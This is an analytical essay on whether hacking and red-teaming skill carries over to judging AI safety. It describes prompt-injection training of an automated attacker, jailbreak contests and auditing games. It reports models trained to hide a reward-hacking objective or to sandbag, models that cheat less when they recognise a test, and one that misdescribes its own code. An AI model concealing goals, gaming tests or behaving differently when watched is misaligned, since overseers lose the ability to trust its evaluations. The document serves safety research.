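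Feffer and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that instructions "strongly shape" the outcome of red teaming. By one standard measure, the instructions, the kind of harm and the target model together explained only about a tenth of the variation between attacks. The examples and definitions also came from only five sets of instructions, so some other difference between the sets could be responsible for the results. The main patterns did hold when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker.

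All the attackers in this experiment were language models, which can be sensitive to small changes in wording, so the figures may not apply to people. But instructions can also affect how people perform, as they did for Braz's code reviewers. If two groups of testers worked from different instructions, a difference of a few percentage points between them is therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill.

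A fair comparison would give everyone the same model, hours, pay, instructions and judges, and vary only what the testers know. For a medical chatbot, the four groups could be nurses, nurses with a month's practice at jailbreaking, attack experts with no medical training, and people with neither kind of knowledge. Doctors who didn't know which group had drawn out a reply could rate how much harm it would do. The results would show whether each kind of knowledge helps on its own, and whether it is better to train nurses to attack or to pair them with attack experts.

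### When the testers find nothing

The two models that resisted every attack at FAR.AI could still be vulnerable to many others. By the rule for failed attacks, no successes in 1,000 random attempts means that at most about 0.3% of such attacks would be universal. The software can make more than 100 million combinations, so that limit still allows for roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures are better evidence of robustness, because the expert's choices had worked much more often than random ones on the other two models. Neither set included attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

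They therefore use their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails lacks protections that other companies already use, but one that passes may still be insecure. This is a sensible way to use a checklist, and it leaves someone else to decide whether a model is safe enough.

A contest that keeps producing successes also leaves that decision open. In Dziemian's competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, to the end. If the entrants had been running out of failures to find, the success rate should have dropped. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the later successes may have been small variations on attacks that had already worked. Someone experienced could help sort the successes by underlying weakness and see whether new weaknesses were still appearing.

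Domain experts can also help find harms that an exercise missed. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions never covered. A pharmacist who read the list of what 2,000 attackers had tried might notice that nobody had asked about drug interactions, which would be a good reason to delay a release. None of these exercises tested how well attackers, clinicians or anyone else can decide that a model is ready, because the organisers never scored testers on a verdict that a model was safe.

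## Automated attackers and what they reveal about the skill

In most of the red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, software carried out the attacks. If a program can learn to attack from practice alone, hackers may be wrong that only a person can have their skill, even if they are right that it is hard to write down. In 2026, OpenAI came close to testing this with an AI attacker called GPT-Red.

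### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red*. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its opponents were a varied group of defender models that were learning too. Much of the training concerned prompt injection, and a round went roughly like this:

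1. The training program gives a defender a task, such as searching the web, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
2. The attacker may change one thing that the defender will read, for instance a single search result. It tries drafts on the defender, sees what happens and revises them.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automated checks reject any attack that a real outsider could not have carried out, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
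4. The defender does its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the task.
5. The program adjusts both models to make the behaviour that earned rewards more likely.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. When it faced several defenders with different weaknesses, it had to probe each one, and an attack that beat one defender often failed against the others. Varied experience set Votipka's hackers apart from ordinary testers, and it seems to help automated attackers as well.

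GPT-Red's training also met Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. The model's first attacks were crude, and complex attacks appeared only later.

GPT-Red did not learn from practice alone. GPT-5.5 had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, which presumably included published attacks. People also had to define what counted as a valid failure. In some exercises, attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules by getting harmless replies that the automatic marker counted as violations. A person can see that this isn't a security problem. Knowing which failures matter depends on what people care about, so it probably belongs to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

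### GPT-Red and human red teamers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios from the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. The researchers removed the contestants' attacks and had GPT-Red write its own against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Some of that gap comes from repeated attempts. Without the special training, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could test drafts on the target. The contestants could test their attacks too, but a program can test far more drafts than a person can.

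Wallace and colleagues caution that the result "does not imply that GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers", because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack. The test fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so it did not measure whether an attacker could think of a new place to look, as Shea-Blymyer did at DEF CON by noticing that the model card left out legal advice.

Automated attackers can find new classes of attack too. An early version of GPT-Red found one that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, although other researchers discovered it at about the same time. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote attack programs that outperformed more than 30 published ones.

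GPT-Red's skill also carried over to targets it had not trained on. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its attack goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also kept making progress on the harder of ten data-theft tasks, where GPT-5.5 stalled. This is near transfer, because GPT-Red was using a familiar kind of attack on new targets.

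### Scripts and persistence on Crucible

An older comparison also shows how much persistence matters. The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a collection of CTF challenges in which the target is a language model. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The automation can be as simple as a script that sends one variation after another, with no AI planning the attack.

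Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8. One script succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Mulla and colleagues also labelled every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the most persistent users count as automated by definition. People who can write a script are probably also more experienced. The gap of 22 percentage points combines the effects of automation, persistence and experience, and the data can't separate them.

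Users who only automated their attacks solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined automation with manual work solved 63.1%. Many in the second group may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement hurts performance. People who succeeded by hand also tended to finish sooner, but this could be because people rarely write scripts for puzzles they can solve by hand in two minutes.

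### Teaching exercises and real research code

AI agents, like people, can have trouble moving from exercises to real targets. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defenses against adversarial examples, as specialists like Carlini do. The first of its two sets of defenses contained 24 published defenses that the creators of a self-study course had rewritten to make them easy to analyse.

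The second set contained 51 implementations of defenses from real research. To find them, the researchers searched about 612,000 papers and narrowed these to 211 defenses with public code. They discarded most of those because they couldn't get the code to run within a few hours. An agent succeeded if its altered images cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Research defenses broken |
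|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defenses. A high score on the exercises did not guarantee a high score on real code, even though the goal and the type of attack were the same. However, the two sets contained different defenses, so the research defenses may have been harder to break for reasons other than being real code.

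The paper's first version, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), records where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defenses running in the form it needed. It got a gradient for 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Much of what the agents lacked, then, was skill with messy old code, which has little to do with thinking like an attacker.

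Written instructions didn't make up for this. The agents did no better when they could read the paper describing a defense. Even a paper explaining how someone had already broken it made no significant difference. Collins's laser builders had similar trouble with written instructions, although the agents often got stuck before the instructions could help.

These scores date from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the gap may have narrowed.

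### AI teams in hacking contests

More recent results come from hacking contests in which people attempted the same tasks as AI agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, opened to AI teams in March 2025. The first had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. The organisers expected AI to solve about half of them, but four of the seven agents solved 19. The best agent came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge.

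The second contest, a week later, drew more than 8,000 teams and had 62 challenges, which were more varied than those in the first. The best agent solved 20 and finished in the top 10%. One of Palisade's agents had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest but solved only 5 of 62 in the second. Its software wasn't designed to interact with outside machines, which about two thirds of the new challenges required. As with the old TensorFlow code, this failure reflects the agent's tools more than its grasp of security.

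Anthropic reported that Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, a difficult contest held in April 2025. It also reported that in a contest for technology companies that June, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, but solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

By November 2025, the strongest teams using AI were close to the best human team. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a contest run by Hack The Box, a company that provides hacking exercises, in which teams with and without AI attempted the same 36 challenges. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster but solved at most 32, while one human team solved all 36. Overall, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69, so AI made less difference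 where the people were already very good.

The results from 2026 are mixed. In July, an AI entrant came 18th in the finals of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul (Newsway, 2026). But at the start of December, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyberattack test in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The test simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research (Digital Journal, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). This is much closer to a real break-in than a puzzle is, though the designers presumably made sure there was a way in.

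Staff at the security consultancy Include Security watched AI do very well at a 2026 contest, but the company's *CTFs in the AI Era* argues that this success doesn't carry over as well to professional assessments. The company sells such assessments, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

AI has also made contest results a less reliable guide to a person's skill. The organisers of LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, banned AI completely and were surprised by how much players liked the ban. They told EPFL that the ban made differences in skill between teams visible again. An employer hiring for hacking skill now has to ask whether the contest a candidate won allowed AI.

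### People using AI in a contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, during a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The researchers gave participants an AI assistant and recorded their conversations with it.

Skill with AI seemed to make up for some lack of hacking knowledge. Among participants who reported little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% earned middling or high scores. Among those who reported little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. The highest scorers tended to report both. These groups were small. Judging by the percentages, the first had about 11 people.

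The result is also less surprising given that Tang and colleagues measured AI skill by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved ten has practised solving them, even if they don't consider themselves knowledgeable about hacking. The study may partly show that people who have done well at these challenges with AI's help tend to do so again.

Most participants said beforehand that they preferred to understand the AI's commands before running them, but they usually ran them straight away and pasted the results back, typically within about 23 seconds. They almost never rejected a suggestion. On hard challenges, participants with little hacking knowledge often spent a long time pursuing a wrong idea with the AI, while more knowledgeable participants told it what they had noticed and which explanations seemed likely.

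The researchers also gave the challenges to AI agents working without people. The best agent, at a cost of about $95, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second. Its developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional hints. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. That comparison isn't fair, because the hints came after the contest and the human teams had no such second chance.

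One of the hints suggests what experience can still add. The agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its computer didn't have. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the program's code instead. This person could tell that the search was failing because of the agent's method, much as the Russian physicist suspected a low reading from a sapphire crystal. That skill is also useful for judging safety.

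### Tasks that give no quick score

All these tests score attackers on finding failures. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red teaming has no standard definition of success and argues that automation should complement human judgment. People still have to decide which failures a program should look for, even if it can find all of them.

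Rating risk is harder to learn through self-play than attacking, because a program can check in moments whether an attack worked but not how much harm it would do in the world. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, for which the researchers used scoring guides to measure how close a reply came to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red learned to produce replies with high scores, which is different from learning whether the scores matched the real danger. Developers could train a model to rate ordinary software flaws using records of which ones criminals later used, but they can't do the same for catastrophic harm from AI.

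People can also find a flaw and misjudge its importance. OpenAI described how testers at CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, found flaws in one of its AI agents and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, the testers combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself, which worked about half the time. Correcting their first judgment took knowledge of both ordinary software and AI models.

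GPT-Red's results could easily give false reassurance about safety. OpenAI used its attacks to train a newer model, GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. But the researchers also kept some strong attacks and whole types of scenario out of the training. These involved text planted in material the model reads, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. The two kinds of attack aren't directly comparable, but a company that looked only at the first figure would be far too confident.

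Planted flaws can provide a better basis for a verdict. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched software for flaws and repaired them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of 70 known flaws, or 77%. A company can use a detection rate like this to work out how strongly a fruitless search suggests that no flaws remain, if any remaining flaw is as easy to find as the known ones. The systems also found 18 real-world flaws outside that list, and nobody knows how many others they missed.

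Self-play could provide practice at such verdicts. Wallace and colleagues saved successive versions of their attacker and defenders, and later attackers were nearly always better at breaking every version of the defender. A model could study an early attacker's failed attempts against a defender and estimate the chance that a later attacker would succeed. Researchers could then run the later attacker and score the estimate. If experienced red teamers judged the same cases, comparing Brier scores would show whether they or the model better understand what a failed search proves, at least for attackers that a company can already build.

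## Whether an attacker's outlook suits AI alignment

The tests described so far mostly checked whether someone could make a model break a known rule. AI alignment is the broader problem of building AI systems with the goals and habits their developers intended, including in situations nobody has thought to test. Since at least 2017, people who work on alignment have disagreed about whether computer security is a good guide to it. They have mostly argued by analogy, though some recent experiments also bear on the question.

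### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In two fictional dialogues, he made the best-known case for bringing the security mindset to alignment. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral, a security professional, tries to explain to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to build.

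Coral describes a program that accepts 1,000 bytes of input. Of the about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, 10¹⁰⁰ make the program misbehave. A computer could try a billion random inputs a second until the end of the universe without hitting a bad one, but someone who understands the program may be able to find one on purpose. Coral thinks the search matters more than whether the searcher is hostile. Anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Training an AI model selects strongly for high scores, so this could happen to an AI even if nobody is attacking it.

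Yudkowsky then distinguishes two kinds of security thinking. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder skill, which Amber suggests calling "deep security", means finding the assumptions that a system's safety rests on and removing as many as possible. An ordinary paranoid who worries about thieves reading a file of passwords will encrypt the file, hide the key, and perhaps encrypt the key too. Someone practising deep security redesigns the system to store only scrambled versions of the passwords, which can't be used to log in, so the system stays fairly safe even if somebody reads the file.

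When Amber asks how to learn the deeper skill, Coral proposes writing down why a system is safe as a series of plain facts, then asking whether one really believes each of them. The first might be that nobody can guess a password. This claim assumes that each password has at least 2⁵⁰ equally likely values and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses, which together put the chance of guessing a particular password below one in a thousand. The limit on guesses rests on further assumptions. If the system makes each connection wait a second between guesses, and an attacker keeps up 300,000 connections for a month, the attacker can make about 780 billion guesses. Anyone who doubts one of these figures can see which part of the argument to check.

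As an example from AI, Yudkowsky recalls suggesting that someone measure how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. When the person he was talking to said such rapid progress was unlikely, Yudkowsky answered that the design shouldn't depend on anyone's guess about the speed. The system could stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, which would work whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond.

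Ordinary paranoia resembles finding failures, and deep security is closer to judging safety. The *security mindset* summary page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this dispute took place, makes the same distinction. Somebody could keep finding and patching flaws forever, whereas a secure system needs a positive argument with few assumptions, each of them very certain. The number of assumptions matters because ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, have only about a 60% chance of all being true.

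The best-known argument for a security mindset in alignment gives limited support to hiring hackers. Yudkowsky thinks that many people who can invent clever attacks lack the deeper skill, and that this skill may be partly innate. On his view, a long list of break-ins shows that someone can invent attacks, which is the easier skill.

It is also hard to check whether the harder half exists as a separate skill. Coral calls it "not entirely effable" and admits to "wildly guessing" that the exercise with assumptions would train it. One of Yudkowsky's main pieces of evidence is that many websites require capitals and punctuation in passwords instead of measuring how hard a password is to guess. A reader objected that programmers may know that measuring would be better but choose the rule because it is quick to write and stops customers from using "password". The reader also suspected that ordinary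 and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum. People can use the exercise, a written procedure much like a premortem, without settling that question.

The second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is about who should have the skill. Amber has invested in a company that wants to build drones that buy and sell goods, and hopes Coral will give its unworried boss a few tips. Coral thinks this would be useless, because the odds against the drones being secure are a million to one and good advice might improve them only to 200,000 to one. For a familiar product, a careful programmer can look up good practice and use components that professionals have checked. A new kind of system has no such practice to copy, so somebody with the deeper skill has to be in charge, or at least be a co-founder whom the others trust.

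Those odds are invented, and Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the conversation. But the distinction between familiar and new systems helps explain why a checklist might work well for a website and badly for an AI model. The dialogue also raises a problem for anyone recruiting experts, because Coral believes that people without deep security can't recognise who has it and tend to hire someone who talks impressively about risk.

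### Twenty years of software failures

In *Security Mindset* (2022), a security practitioner who writes under the name elspood draws similar conclusions from more than twenty years of attacking and defending systems for a living.

Every year, elspood tested one client's website and found that the same form let an attacker insert code into a page that other people would see. The client kept adding filters to block whatever elspood had typed the year before, but never fixed the cause, which was the way the site displayed text. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by ordinary paranoia. However, elspood recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because the software industry had to see many examples of this flaw before people understood the proper fix.

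elspood expected alignment researchers to have a harder time, since they probably wouldn't get to see several real examples of each kind of failure. That now looks too pessimistic for failures short of catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writing in December 2026, mentions several recent incidents in which AI agents did not behave as intended, including one during its own testing. Researchers can study those incidents the way the software industry studied its flaws. The worry still applies to a failure so bad that nobody gets to learn from it.

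Several of the other lessons have little to do with thinking like an attacker. The best predictor of how many security flaws an organisation had was how strongly its leaders supported security, including through pay. One employer threatened to sack any developer who marked a flaw as fixed without fixing it. Teams did much better if one or two members took a special interest in security. elspood also asked developers to think of at least three ways to abuse every new feature. A person could learn all this by working in a security department without breaking into anything, and a company can write it into its rules.

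The post ends with a forecast that an AI with vast powers and the wrong goals would by default destroy humanity. elspood says this forecast rests on "intuition gained by 20 years of seeing how software mistakes are made". By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, that intuition deserves trust about websites, where the client's form failed again every year and elspood could see it fail. elspood has had no such feedback about advanced AI, but does know from experience that programmers still can't reliably secure simple web applications after decades of trying. This is a good reason to doubt a company that says its much more complicated system is safe, but it doesn't show how likely the system is to have bad goals, or what would happen if it did.

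### Whether alignment has an adversary

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a long reply to an interview with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to which alignment research is promising or how hard it will be.

Part of the argument is that machine learning behaves very differently from software. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network and barely affect its performance, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic procedure would ruin it. They can also join pieces of different models, or double a model's size without adjusting anything else, and the result often works fine. Pope compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, where intuitions from other fields also fail.

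These examples show that neural networks tolerate changes that nobody designed to cause trouble. They do badly on inputs that somebody selects, as the cat labelled guacamole showed, and Yudkowsky's example of the thousand-byte program was about inputs of that kind. How robust a network is therefore depends on whether something is searching for its weak points.

Pope mainly argues that people working on alignment usually have no adversary. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers soon switch to the remaining 1% and the product becomes almost worthless. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time would be very close to a solution, because the training process won't change in order to defeat it. Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he denies that either fact makes instilling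 good values adversarial now.

The comparison is right about training, but how reassuring 99% is depends on how much harm a single failure would do. If developers trained 50 advanced models by such a method, and each had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one bad model would be about 40%. That would be acceptable if a bad model did limited harm and people could switch it off, but terrible if one bad model could cause the catastrophe that Yudkowsky fears. The 99% argument therefore can't settle how worried to be, because it assumes that a single failure would be tolerable, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

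Readers who disagreed with Pope argued that an intelligent system can think about its own safeguards, so anyone proposing a safeguard should ask what happens when it does. Pope replied that the mathematics of training doesn't think about anything. One critic accepted this but argued that training searches for whatever program scores well on the goals and data developers choose, so whether the result is hostile depends on that choice. If most choices lead to an AI with unintended goals, the critic argued, developers need to ask how each one could go wrong before they train anything.

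By this stage they had traced their disagreement to how often reasonable training choices produce an AI with bad goals. Experience of breaking into computers provides very little evidence about that. People will have to answer this machine learning question by training models and examining them.

There is some evidence that selection can cause trouble even when no one involved is hostile. In OpenAI's self-play training, the attackers learned to exploit an automatic marker's mistakes. Developers can also apply this kind of pressure by accident. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on an honesty test, it selects partly for honesty and partly for whatever else raises the score. A security professional might well notice this sooner than a colleague who trusts the test. In OpenAI's case, though, people who read the attackers' replies could see what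 had gone wrong, so not every loophole stays hidden until it does harm.

Pope also objects to the standard that a security mindset seems to demand. Enough pain or hunger would make anyone behave badly, he argues, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He thinks it matters more whether someone seeks out or avoids the conditions that would corrupt them. He jokes that nobody would want a parenting book based on the security mindset. One reader replied that parents do imagine how things could go wrong when they childproof a house. Both have a point, since parents childproof to guard against accidents but teach values by other means.

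Pope notes that experienced people can all be wrong about the same thing. Learning theorists once had good reasons to think that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new. They began to revise the theory only after such networks had worked. People with long experience of failure may similarly expect too much failure in a new field.

### What a failed attack says about ordinary use

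In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers about adversarial examples, Carlini gave a more careful argument for using attackers. He told the audience he was "probably one of the least knowledgeable people about alignment" in the room. He explained that he studies attackers partly because they help to estimate the worst case. If someone trying hard to make a model deceive its user can't manage it, he argued, then the model won't do so by chance with no attacker involved.

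This argument is valid for a perfect search, because if no input makes the model deceive anyone, then no ordinary input does. Real attackers try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the argument depends on how much better than chance they are at finding inputs that cause deception.

If one ordinary request in ten million leads a model to deceive its user, and the model receives a hundred million requests a day, it will deceive about ten people a day. A tester who makes 10,000 attempts would have to be a thousand times better than chance to expect to see one deception. Skilled attackers probably are that much better at finding a failure they have in mind, but they may be no better than chance, or even worse, at finding one in a subject that hasn't occurred to them. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, rarely tried the kinds of requests for advice that led to many of the users'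 complaints about another chatbot.

The attacker must also be looking for the same failure we are worried about. Someone who spends a month failing to get weapon instructions from a model has learned almost nothing about whether it gives dishonest summaries of its own work. The attacker's inputs also have to cover the situations in which the model will be used. A search through single messages can't rule out a failure that appears only after six hours of work on a large program.

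We learn much less about ordinary use from successful attacks. Coral's program would run for ever on random inputs, but a clever attacker might break it in a day. An attack is more informative when it resembles something a user might do anyway. At DEF CON in 2024, the winning entry made a model summarise laws that did not exist, and a confused member of the public could easily ask about one. A successful attack can also disprove an assumption. If a company's safety case includes the claim that a model never reveals certain information, one strange prompt that extracts the information disproves the claim, even if no customer would ever type it.

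Attackers have rarely failed against language models for long enough to provide the reassurance Carlini had in mind. Every model in the large prize contest of 2025 broke its rules repeatedly. Carlini also pointed out that nobody has a formula for deciding whether a reply explains how to build a bomb, although there is one for deciding whether a picture has the wrong label. He thought text might be easier to defend than images, because an attacker has far fewer possible changes to choose from, but that it would be harder to know whether a defense had succeeded.

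Carlini advised avoiding versions of the alignment problem that can be solved only by solving adversarial examples first. Pope would probably agree. Both think perfect resistance to attack is likely unattainable, although Carlini came to that view by spending years breaking defenses other people had proposed.

### Auditing games

Some researchers have used auditing games to test directly whether people can discover what is wrong with a model. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and other people, who aren't told what it is, try to find it. The game is a trial run for an alignment audit, in which investigators look for goals or habits that a model's developers did not intend.

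In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have an objective related to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, and to conceal that objective when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective. In a later exercise of this kind, the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Auditors who could only send the models messages and read their replies could not tell which ones were sandbagging.

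Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which suggests that the task is feasible, but four teams are too few to show why a team succeeds or fails. A team might succeed because its members had experience of attacks, knew more about how models learn, had better tools or happened to try the right question early. Researchers also can't repeat the game with the same people, who now know the answer.

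AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. Sheshadri's team trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give Anthropic's researchers only praise. Half the versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. Within each half, some were trained more strongly than others not to confess.

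The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It questioned each target at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It could always chat with the target normally, and it usually had one extra tool. The table shows some of the results, each based on 16 investigations of every target model.

| What the investigator could use | Hidden behaviour identified |
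|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the target write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the opening words of many of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
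| Chat, plus adjustments to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools show how the model behaves outside its usual role as an assistant. When the target model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write users' messages, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then asked for feedback while claiming to work for different companies, and usually identified the bias, which it rarely did with chat alone.

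The same tools without a helper model were no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. The target's training mattered at least as much. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator identified 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, and most of the extra tools made the investigator slightly worse on it.

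So tools can make a large difference when the investigator's ability stays the same. But the investigator sometimes had the evidence and didn't understand it, which suggests that ability matters too. The Petri summaries correctly described one target growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator put this down to flattery. Another target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that examined its internal activity pointed to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy.

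Experience attacking systems might lead to better hypotheses or to the wrong ones. Petri's standard scenarios are largely about opportunities for serious sabotage. Investigators that read its transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as those that could only chat with it, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. A hacker used to looking for dramatic failures could make the same mistake with a model whose only fault is flattery. The closest match in security may be the reverse engineers Votipka studied, who form guesses about an unfamiliar program and test them with small experiments.

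AuditBench also makes the auditor's job easier than it would be in practice. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the auditor knows this, just as a contestant in a capture-the-flag competition knows there is a flag. The score therefore includes no penalty for false positives on models without a planted behaviour. The planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than ones that develop on their own, because brief extra training tends to leave recognisable traces.

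Anyone can download the 56 models, so a comparison of human auditors would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit penetration testers, machine-learning engineers and professional interviewers, record each person's years of experience, and give them all the same tools and hours. Some of the models should have no hidden behaviours. If the penetration testers found more of the hidden behaviours without raising more false alarms, that would be the first good reason to think their skill extends to alignment audits.

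### A target that suspects a test

A language model can often detect that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas an ordinary program does the same thing for a tester as for a customer. Security has a partial precedent in malicious software that checks whether it is running on an analyst's computer and, if so, suppresses its harmful behavior. People who study such software have some practice with targets that behave differently under examination, but people who test websites usually have none.

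This awareness seems to be spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as American models within a few months. For instance, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how this can change a result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a honeypot, a test that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

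Fable 5.2 also behaved almost perfectly in most of the other honeypots that peralice tried. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that contained exploitable mistakes, and it sometimes misdescribed what its own code did. It may therefore have behaved well in the honeypots partly because it recognised them. The work took only a couple of days, the main comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

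In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions in safety tests with how they respond to similar ones in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although a model that notices a test might be expected to behave better in it. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

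Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Saying only that this was an evaluation had no significant effect. Models performed much better when told the test's true purpose and much worse when told a false one. This may fit with peralice's result, since the sentence peralice added revealed that the benchmark was about behaviour. What a model is told about a test's purpose seems to matter more than whether it is told that it is being tested.

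That is a problem for people who learned their judgment by attacking software. They are used to quick, reliable feedback, but a model that infers what they are looking for can give them a misleading answer just as quickly. It also adds a condition to Carlini's argument, because a failed attack puts a limit on ordinary failures only if the model responds to the attacker as it would to anyone else. If it refuses because the request looks like a test, the refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to one that doesn't.

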